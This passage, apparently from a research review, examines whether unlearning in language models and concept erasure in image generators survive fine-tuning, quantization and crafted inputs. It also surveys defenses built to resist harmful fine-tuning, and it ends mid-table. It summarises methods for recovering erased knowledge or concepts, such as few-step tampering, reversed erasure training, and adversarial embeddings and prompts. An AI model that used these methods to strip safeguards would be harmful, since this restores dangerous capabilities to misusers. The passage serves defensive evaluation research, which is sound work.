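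An experiment with lists of first names suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the model produced the pair again in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, but the pair never came back if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the association between them, so retraining on one name brought back the other.

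In this experiment, related text worked much better than unrelated text. Gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests and a list of women's names in 20%. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that topic played a limited role and that similar sentence structure was the main driver. This makes accidental relearning harder to foresee, because a company could avoid sensitive subjects in its training data and still use sentences structured like those in the forget set.

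RMU did better in one of Hu and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning easily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. Most other studies of RMU use multiple-choice questions, so there is less evidence that a fine-tuned RMU model can write out dangerous instructions than that it can recognize correct answers.

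### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

If a model answers a question after fine-tuning, it may have recovered the answer or learned it during fine-tuning. We can't tell which from the number of training steps, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need to learn the same facts for the first time. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish the two.

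One test starts with facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The model is made to unlearn both groups, retrained on T alone, and then tested on V. Retraining on T does not supply the answers to V, so if the model scores above chance on V, that information must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

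Suppose T has 628 facts and V has 157, the sizes Deeb and Roger used, and each question has four options. Random guessing would get about 39 of the questions in V right. The table uses invented results to compare the original model with two possible outcomes of unlearning.

| Model | Right answers on V before retraining on T | Right answers on V after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 118 | 120 |
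| Unlearned, with the facts hidden | 47 | 108 |
| Unlearned, with the facts removed | 39 | 39 |

Before retraining, the two unlearned models look similar. Retraining on T teaches both models its 628 facts, but only the model with hidden facts improves on V, because whatever was suppressing T was also suppressing V. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as an unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate is 108/120, or 90%, for the model with hidden facts and 39/120, or about 33%, for the model without them, so even complete removal would not bring it down to zero.

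The argument fails if some of the answers in V can be inferred from T. Deeb and Roger therefore removed overlapping questions from WMDP and made up a set of random names and birth years in which no fact can be inferred from another. After training on T, a model that had not previously been trained on these birthdays answered at most 31.2% of V correctly, not far above guessing.

The researchers tested three unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on retained material, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept the loss of other knowledge to 5% or less. In one test, retraining on T brought back most of the forgotten facts even after RMU had been applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

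The exception was the made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Their recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they can control exactly what the model has seen. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can overstate how robust a method would be on knowledge from the original training, which is where dangerous knowledge would normally come from.

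A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the facts were still in the model, but a low one does not prove that they are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still reporting others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, so their test can detect at least some selective hiding. The test only works for separate facts and can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

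### How few steps it takes

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training, added one that Tamirisa and colleagues had published, and tested all 65 against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives biology accuracy on WMDP for the best version from each method under the strongest attack of each type. The last column gives a rating out of 10 for the quality of longer answers before any attack.

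| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
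| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of this fine-tuning used papers on the forgotten subject, so part of the gain could be new learning, but a model can learn little from one step on 64 examples. By the standards of the cheap-removal test, these attacks take almost no effort.

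TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues designed to resist fine-tuning, was the only method that mostly held up. But its models often struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable.

A developer who tested these models only with prompts would have badly misjudged most of them. With representation rerouting, the score rose from 26% to 28% under the best prompt attack and to 66% under tampering. In 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack did. All the models were derived from a single model with eight billion weights, so these figures may not hold exactly for larger models.

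### Compression can undo unlearning

People who run models on laptops or phones often compress them by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring back unlearned content without any training. Before compression, models unlearned with methods meant to leave the rest of the model intact retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. Compression to eight bits made little difference.

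The cause is rounding. With N bits per weight, quantization replaces a weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, four-bit rounding uses steps of 25 and eight-bit rounding uses steps of about 1.56. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 25, which erases the change, while eight-bit rounding preserves it by giving about 29.7 and 32.8. Unlearning usually makes small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and coarse rounding can erase enough of them to leave a model much like a compressed copy of the one before unlearning.

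Rounding discards information and can't add knowledge to a model, so this is further evidence that the content was never removed. The main experiments used news articles and the Harry Potter novels, however, so the effect on dangerous knowledge could be larger or smaller. Zhang and colleagues tried bigger changes to selected parts of the model. For one method, this cut the compressed model's overlap with the text of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 on a 100-point scale, but its score on related material it was meant to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

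Compression can therefore be a form of accidental tampering, since someone who only wants a smaller model may restore what the developer took out.

### The wrapper explanation

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why knowledge comes back so fast. It argues that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and usually adds a small transformation, called a wrapper, on top of an existing ability. If the original model computes f(x), the fine-tuned one computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper, so f works as before once g is removed.

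Researchers studied this in small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the training strings, the second count always differed from the first by a fixed amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount, without learning to count the new one. In experiments like this, deleting a few weights or training for a few steps on the original task was often enough to bring the old ability back. The researchers saw similar results in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

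The wrapper explanation fits much of the evidence on unlearning. It would explain why RMU failed when Łucki and colleagues deleted under 1% of the weights, and why single training steps recovered so much knowledge in Che and colleagues' tests. It also fits the results for the made-up birthdays, since knowledge added by fine-tuning may sit closer to the surface, where later training can reach it.

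Wrappers are a plausible result of training because the retain term penalizes changes to the model's other behavior, and suppressing knowledge of a subject at one point disturbs that behavior less than finding and altering every weight that helps store the knowledge. But Jain and colleagues worked with small models and did not study methods designed to delete knowledge, so their experiments support this explanation mostly by analogy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the mechanism behind relearning as poorly understood.

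### Newer unlearning methods

Several methods from 2026 try to make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* focuses on the minor components of a model's internal representations and uses Deeb and Roger's split into T and V as its test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes breaking up the forget set's repetitive sentence structure before unlearning, and reports that this consistently suppressed relearning from harmless text and did less damage to the model's other abilities. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to toxic language and uses the attacks from Łucki and colleagues, including fine-tuning on ten examples. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes hardened methods that simulate an attacker's changes to the weights during unlearning.

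Other new work still aims mainly to lower test scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that gives two models lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU does. This is an improvement for a company that controls access to its model, but it is weak evidence that the edit would last in released weights, because RMU had already brought accuracy close to guessing and the knowledge still came back.

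These results are provisional because the people who proposed the methods also ran the tests. RMU also looked robust in its developers' tests until Łucki and colleagues designed attacks specifically against it. Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. For this reason, some developers now try to filter it out of the training data, or train a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning.

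## Do concepts erased from an image model stay erased?

Concepts erased from an image model often come back when someone trains the model further, even on unrelated pictures. When the model is first released, asking for an erased concept by name usually no longer produces it. How long the erasure lasts depends on the method, the concept and how researchers measure whether the concept has returned.

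Many people fine-tune image generators. With a handful of photographs, someone can teach a model to draw their own dog or imitate the look of a product line, then publish the result for others to use. If such training undoes an erasure, it is another case of accidental tampering.

### How noise becomes a picture

Most of this research uses early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator with three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. A network called a U-Net builds a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands it into the full image.

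The U-Net learns by predicting noise. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a picture, and the U-Net predicts that noise from the noisy picture x, the caption c and the step t, which shows how much noise there is. If ε_θ stands for the prediction of a model with weights θ, training makes this quantity small on average:

‖ε − ε_θ(x, c, t)‖²

To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each of perhaps fifty steps, the U-Net predicts the noise in the image, and the program removes part of it.

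The U-Net can also predict the noise without any prompt, which gives ε_θ(x, t). The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Image generators exaggerate that pull at every step, a technique known as guidance:

guided prediction = ε_θ(x, t) + α · [ε_θ(x, c, t) − ε_θ(x, t)], with α greater than 1

### ESD: training the model to steer away

Erasure can use the same difference in reverse. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions are written ε₀ here, and trains a second copy to make this prediction whenever the prompt is the concept c:

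ε_θ(x, c, t) ← ε₀(x, t) − η · [ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

The term ε₀(x, t) is the original model's prediction without a prompt, which would lead to some ordinary picture. The bracketed term is the direction toward the concept. The minus sign reverses that direction, and η sets how strongly to steer away from the concept.

This example uses invented values for one number in the compressed picture. The original model predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 for "golf ball", so the concept's direction is 0.3. With α = 3, guidance gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4. With η = 1, ESD trains the new copy to predict 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for "golf ball". If the copy's prediction without a prompt stays at 0.5, guidance now gives 0.5 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.4, so the prompt moves the picture away from golf balls.

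The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims for a model in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c | x) equals the gradient of log P(x | c) minus the gradient of log P(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability, so substituting the predictions for the gradients gives the training target.

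ESD needs only the concept's name, not photographs of it, because the model generates the half-finished pictures it trains on. Developers can train only the cross-attention layers, which bring the words of the prompt into the picture. This version, ESD-x, mostly affects prompts that name the concept. Training the other layers instead (ESD-u) affects the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, because ESD-u also removed parts of Van Gogh's style from other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

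Gandikota and colleagues, who introduced ESD, wrote that, unlike a separate filter, it removed concepts permanently and made the weights safe to distribute. The training target doesn't guarantee this. It specifies what the model should predict for a given prompt, much as the RMU loss specifies activations for a given text, and it doesn't measure whether the weights still contain information about what a golf ball looks like.

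### UCE: changing what a word means

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) proposed a faster method, UCE, which edits only the cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies a word's embedding c by one matrix to produce a key, which determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and by another to produce a value, which determines what the word contributes there.

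UCE replaces each old matrix W₀ with a new one, W. For every concept cᵢ in a list E to be erased, it picks a target output vᵢ, usually the output that W₀ gave for a blander concept. An artist's name might get the output for "art", for example. For every concept cⱼ in a list P to be kept, the output should stay the same. UCE therefore looks for the W that minimizes:

Σ over E of ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

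This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the exact answer without any training:

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once with little loss of picture quality. A standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 14.5 to 15.1. When they erased 500 artists, it rose to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

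ESD trains the network to steer away from a concept, while UCE links the concept's name to something else. After a UCE edit, the model may treat a painter's name as little more than the word "art", but the layers that could generate that painter's style are unchanged.

### Missing, or only unreachable by name?

If erasure only cuts the link between a name and a picture, some other input should still produce the picture. Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested this on seven erasure methods, five of which edit the weights, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They left the models unchanged after erasure and searched for embeddings that match no real word and would make the models draw the erased concept.

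They found such embeddings for all seven methods. When the prompt named the object, a classifier recognized it in 0.2% of the pictures from ESD models and 2.9% of those from UCE models. With the artificial embeddings, the figures were 60.1% and 59.4%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For the other three methods that edit weights, the figures were 40% to 46%.

An artificial embedding might carry the concept into the model, so producing the concept this way would not prove that the weights still contained it. Pham and colleagues checked this by searching for embeddings of things a model had probably never seen, and of a digit left out when they trained a small model on handwritten digits. The search worked much worse in both cases, so most of what it recovered from the erased models must have been there already. They kept the weights fixed in their tests because they considered fine-tuning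 on pictures of the concept a trivial way to bring it back.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept but steers away from it. In removal, pictures of the concept become unlikely whatever the input, so the model draws something similar instead. They compared seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, using several tests that do not change the weights. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept. In the test of half-finished pictures, the original model did the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest.

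| Method | Prompt names the concept | Artificial embedding | Finishing a started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

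All seven methods look successful on the test in the first column, which is the one developers run most often. UCE and both versions of ESD are closer to avoidance than to removal. The methods that came closer to removal did the most damage to the rest of the model. After gradient ascent (training in reverse), which came closest, the model drew unrelated things recognizably only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE. The task vector method, which trains a model toward the concept and then subtracts that change from the weights, also did considerable damage.

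A model that passes one test of erasure may fail another. STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains against them, held up well against artificial embeddings but often completed a picture that the original model had started. Adding extra random noise during generation sometimes brought back a church that the other searches had missed. Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in masked parts of pictures, and every method scored between 62% and 69%. Those figures are less informative because the classifier looked at the whole picture, including the part that had never been masked.

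It isn't always clear what complete removal should include. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose the related style of Edvard Munch. A developer who wants to remove every trace of a concept will probably have to lose some related concepts too.

### Retraining on the erased concept

Someone who has the weights can also train the concept back in. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this to models edited with the erasure methods ESD and UCE, using two simple methods they had not tried to optimize. One fine-tuned the model on a few pictures of the erased concept, as people do to personalize a model. The other ran ESD's training in the opposite direction.

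A classifier recognized ten kinds of object in 74.9% of the original model's pictures and 0.5% of the pictures from the ESD models. Fine-tuning the ESD models on pictures of the concept raised the figure to 47.0%, while reversed training instead raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original. UCE had erased less, leaving 11.2%, which rose to 58.3% with fine-tuning and 48.8% with reversed training. Restoring one object on a single gaming graphics card took an average of about four minutes with fine-tuning and six with reversed training.

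Neither method's erasure survives, then, because both can be undone with little effort. Liu and Zhang also conclude that the concepts had stayed in the weights all along, but their evidence for this is weaker. Fine-tuning on pictures of churches can teach a model to draw churches even if the concept had been fully erased. In their tests on art styles, fine-tuned ESD models matched descriptions of the style far better than the original model had (0.67 against 0.22 on a similarity score), so some of what they produced must have been newly learned. The reversed training is weak evidence for a different reason. The notation suggests that its target comes from the original model, though the text describes signals inside the erased one. If the target does come from the original, the training copies the concept back from that model, and anyone who had the original would have no need to do this.

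Deeb and Roger dealt with the same difficulty in language models by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. For image models, the nearest equivalent is to fine-tune on pictures that don't contain the erased concept and see whether the concept returns.

### What harmless customization does

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call such a return "concept resurgence" and show that it can happen unintentionally. They point out that developers often update a model in small steps, some adding or improving concepts and others erasing them. A developer could therefore undo its own erasure with a later update.

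George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested many combinations of erasure method and concept. In one test, they erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other subjects in turn, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards, with 50 pictures of each. They generated the pictures with instructions to leave out golf balls and used a classifier to discard any that still had one, so the training should have taught the model little or nothing about golf balls.

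The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept before and after this training. MACE is another method that edits the attention layers. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Erased concept | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0% → 54% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 15% |
| Dog | 18% → 100% | 0% → 5% | 28% → 49% |
| Pikachu | 0% → 39% | 0% → 2% | 3% → 24% |
| A film actor's face | 3% → 54% | 4% → 24% | 4% → 33% |
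| Van Gogh's style | 8% → 44% | 31% → 53% | – |
| Nudity | 24% → 73% | – | 16% → 70% |

With ESD, every concept largely came back. With UCE, the objects mostly stayed erased, although it had erased Van Gogh's style poorly to begin with. A method called Receler did best on golf balls, which rose only from 0% to 4%, but nudity returned in 61% of its pictures.

This is good evidence that ESD leaves concepts in the weights, since the new training pictures did not contain them. It is less useful for estimating how often customization brings erased concepts back in practice, because someone who wants a model to draw one dog won't usually train it on 500 pictures of ten subjects. The test sets were also small, with 100 pictures each for golf balls and Van Gogh's style.

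In Lu and colleagues' tests, an artificial embedding could recover more of the erased concept after UCE than after any other method. Yet UCE, surprisingly, resisted harmless fine-tuning better than ESD did on most of the concepts above. A concept can evidently remain in a model without harmless fine-tuning bringing it back. One possible reason is that UCE directly gives an erased name a new meaning, and training on pictures of tennis balls does little to reverse that change, whereas ESD relies on many small changes spread across weights that the new training also uses.

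### Four pictures of a dog

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested something closer to what hobbyists do. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used each of three common customization methods to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. They call an erasure persistent if it survives such training.

They used three measures of how often the erased concept appears. The first uses plain prompts, and the other two, UDA and P4D, use prompts an attacker has crafted to get past the erasure. The table gives the results for guns before and after customization with DreamBooth, a popular method that learns a subject from a few pictures. ResAlign and SHACE, in the bottom two rows, are designed to make erasure last.

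| Method | Plain prompts | UDA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.24 |
| UCE | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| SPM | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.48 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| SHACE | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.02 → 0.08 |

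After training on four pictures of a dog, the ESD model drew a gun for about 25% of the prompts that asked for one, up from 2%. UCE hardly changed on plain prompts, which fits the results for golf balls. But crafted prompts also worked more often against UCE after customization, so testing only plain prompts would have missed part of the weakening of the erasure.

The measures also moved in opposite directions. For ESD, plain prompts and UDA succeeded more often after customization, while the P4D rate fell by half. Customization may disturb the weakness that the P4D prompts exploited, even as it brings guns back for other prompts. But when the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, P4D's success rate against ESD more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports a similar conflict. After MACE had erased nudity, further training raised the classifier's detection rate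 from 16% to 70%, but a score for how well the pictures matched their prompts barely moved, from 0.22 to 0.23. In the study, a concept counts as revived only if both measures pass a threshold, so this case did not qualify.

The results also depend on the fine-tuning method. For guns erased with ESD, the plain-prompt rate reached 0.24 with DreamBooth but only 0.06 with LoRA. On UDA, LoRA had the larger effect, raising the rate to 0.60. A developer who tested only one fine-tuning method with one measure could therefore misjudge how well the erasure holds.

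UCE's advantage disappears when the erased concept is nudity. DreamBooth customization raised UCE's plain-prompt rate from 0.28 to 0.54 and ESD's from 0.44 to 0.50. Many different prompts can produce nudity, so changing the meaning of a few words probably blocks it less well than it blocks guns. Li and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if a detector found any of nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies. A rate of 0.54 therefore does not mean that half the pictures were explicit, though the rates are still useful for comparing the methods.

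This distinction matters in practice because people have used modified image models to make abusive pictures of real people. If ordinary customization gradually undoes an erasure, the erasure gives little protection even before anyone tries to defeat it.

### Planning for later training

One approach to lasting erasure is to simulate the later training while doing the erasing. ResAlign, which came out in 2025, does this, as Li and colleagues describe it, with a mathematical tool called a Moreau envelope. It treats a person who fine-tunes the released weights θ as someone looking for new weights θ′ that do well at their own task without moving far from the start:

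minimize over θ′: L(θ′) + (1 / 2λ) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

L measures how badly the model does at the new task, and λ sets how far the weights may move. The developer wants a θ whose fine-tuned version, θ′, still lacks the concept. Improving θ requires knowing how θ′ changes when θ does, and calculating that through every step of a simulated fine-tuning run would take a lot of memory. The envelope lets the developer estimate the change from the end point alone. ResAlign also trains against a variety of fine-tuning settings, so that the erasure doesn't depend on just one.

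ResAlign did well on nudity in Li and colleagues' tests. After DreamBooth customization, its plain-prompt rate rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, and its UDA rate stayed at 0.38. It was less reliable on guns, where the UDA rate rose from 0.36 to 0.56. Li and colleagues argue that such a method may be less dependable when people fine-tune in ways it did not simulate.

### Keeping the edit out of stable parts of the model

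Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, restricts where the erasure can be stored. Each attention layer in the U-Net has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Fine-tuning changes some heads a lot and others little. When Li and colleagues customized an erased model, they found that the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to those of the original, unerased model than the outputs of other heads did. They concluded that changes made to stable heads during erasure are likely to be undone later, so the erasure should be stored elsewhere.

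SHACE starts by fine-tuning the original model on subjects unrelated to the erased concept and watching how each head's output changes. For a given head, U₀ holds the eight main directions of its output before fine-tuning, and U holds the eight main directions at a later point. Their similarity is

‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. SHACE also measures how much the strength of the output changes. It then ranks the heads, favoring those that stayed the same in every run, and blocks all changes to the top 30 during erasure. The erasure itself uses a target like ESD's, with the addition of pictures and a mixture of related prompts to represent the concept.

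After DreamBooth customization, SHACE had the lowest rate on all three measures for guns. When the customization ran three times as long, the plain-prompt rate reached only 0.08. The plain-prompt rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06 for nudity and from 0.00 to 0.04 for Van Gogh's style. The UDA rate roughly doubled for both, to 0.26 for nudity and 0.20 for Van Gogh's style. The model remained useful for customization, and its pictures resembled the photographed dog about as closely as those from a model without erasure.

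The ranking runs used the same three customization methods as the main test and included a dog as a subject, which may have helped SHACE. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other customization methods. SHACE's plain-prompt rate for guns stayed at 0.04, while ResAlign's reached 0.12 and 0.14. They also customized the model to draw a person and a vase. SHACE still did better on those subjects, but its lead on UDA was smaller. It scored 0.18 and 0.20, compared with 0.22 and 0.24 for ResAlign.

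It is less clear that SHACE works for the reason its inventors give. They repeated the gun experiment with different choices of which heads to leave unchanged:

| Heads left unchanged | Plain prompts | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| 30 most stable | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |
| 30 at random | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.38 |

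Leaving any 30 heads out of the edit prevented most of the erased concept's return on plain prompts, and the least stable heads worked as well as the most stable ones. Leaving out the stable heads gave a much lower UDA rate, but most of that advantage existed before customization. Customization then raised the rate by similar amounts, 0.06 for the stable heads, 0.08 for random ones and 0.10 for the least stable. The experiment therefore supports restricting the edit to part of the model, but only weakly supports the theory about which part. Blocking changes to the stable heads also helped ordinary ESD, lowering its plain-prompt rate for guns after customization from 0.24 to 0.10, though its UDA rate still reached 0.45.

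### Deliberate retraining remains unsolved

All of these customization tests used subjects unrelated to the erased concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, offers no general guarantee against retraining on the erased concept itself. SHACE may therefore survive ordinary adaptation for some concepts, but there is no reason yet to think it would survive deliberate removal, which took Liu and Zhang a few minutes.

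Gao, Pang and colleagues presented meta-unlearning in 2025 to counter this kind of retraining. It prepares the model so that training on the erased concept also damages related harmless concepts that the model had kept. Losing those should make the erased concept harder to rebuild, and an attacker who persists may end up with a worse model. The condition on general ability would then help the defender, though it matters less to someone who wants only one kind of picture. An attacker could also try to repair the harmless concepts with more training. Li and colleagues cite meta-unlearning but did not include it in their comparison, so their results don't show how it compares with the other methods.

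### Newer image and video models

The fine-tuning results above come from Stable Diffusion versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, all released in 2022. Of these results, only those for SHACE include version 2.0, where the plain-prompt rate for guns rose from 0.00 to 0.02 after DreamBooth customization, much as it did on the older versions. None of these experiments tested a video generator.

Many newer image generators use flow matching. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which a picture should change on its way from noise to a finished image, rather than the noise in the picture. Researchers have had to adapt erasure to this design. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes the original ESD method as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, because ESD relies on a predictable sequence of denoising steps that Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't follow.

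That judgment applies to ESD as first published. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies ESD's loss to velocities, so that the model learns to move away from the concept's direction as before. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also erases concepts from flow-matching models, by rewarding the model for leaving the concept out. Erasure is therefore possible on newer designs, but results from 2022 models are a poor guide to whether it lasts, because a different architecture may store a concept in other places and fine-tuning may change other weights. Even SHACE does not carry over directly, since Li and colleagues say that a developer must repeat the search for stable heads on every new model.

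## How are safeguards built to resist later fine-tuning?

ResAlign and meta-unlearning prepare an image generator for training after its release. Researchers have tried a wider range of such methods on language models. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen of these defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorted them by their intended effect on an attacker and by the training loss the developer uses.

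### Two ways to spoil an attack

A successful attack must raise the harmfulness H(θ₂) above φ and keep the ability C(θ₂) close to what it was. A defense can try to prevent either one.

Anchoring defenses are designed to keep H low, so that harmful fine-tuning achieves little. Self-destruction defenses allow harmful fine-tuning but are designed to make C collapse, leaving the attacker with a model too damaged to use. Of the fifteen defenses, twelve are mainly anchoring and three are mainly self-destruction, though some are designed to do both.

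Two losses are enough to describe all of these defenses. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's average prediction error on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfill them. An attacker fine-tunes the model to reduce L_h. The capability loss, L_c, is the same error on ordinary tasks. Every defense also includes a standard alignment loss, L_align, which is small when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on ordinary ones.

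### Four loss templates

Six of the defenses make the safeguard robust to small changes in the model. The developer looks for weights θ that minimize

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

where δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer has decided to consider, and λ sets the weight of the second term. At each step of training, a program looks for the disturbance that hurts the safeguard most, then adjusts θ so that the model still refuses under it. Vaccine disturbs the activations, SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights, and AntiDote uses a second network that generates harmful LoRA patches. LoX aims for a similar result without any training, by strengthening the main directions in which safety training had already moved the weights.

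Another template tries to remove harmful information:

L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R(θ)

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. Training also reduces R, which measures how much usable structure is left in the model's activations when it processes harmful text. This is meant to leave an attacker's fine-tuning with little to build on.

Look-ahead defenses simulate the attack before release:

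L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack, and R penalizes the properties the developer does not want those weights to have. Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the resulting drop in the harmful loss L_h. For a small step of fixed length s, that drop is roughly s · ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of L_h, so in effect Booster penalizes a large gradient. CTRAP uses the same template to make the model self-destruct. It also simulates one harmful step, but it trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

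The remaining template ties harmful gains to lost ability, without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

L_couple is small when lowering the harmful loss would raise the capability loss. SEAM creates this link by working directly on the gradients of the two losses. SDD creates it through the training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated harmless text. Training this behavior away is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

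| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
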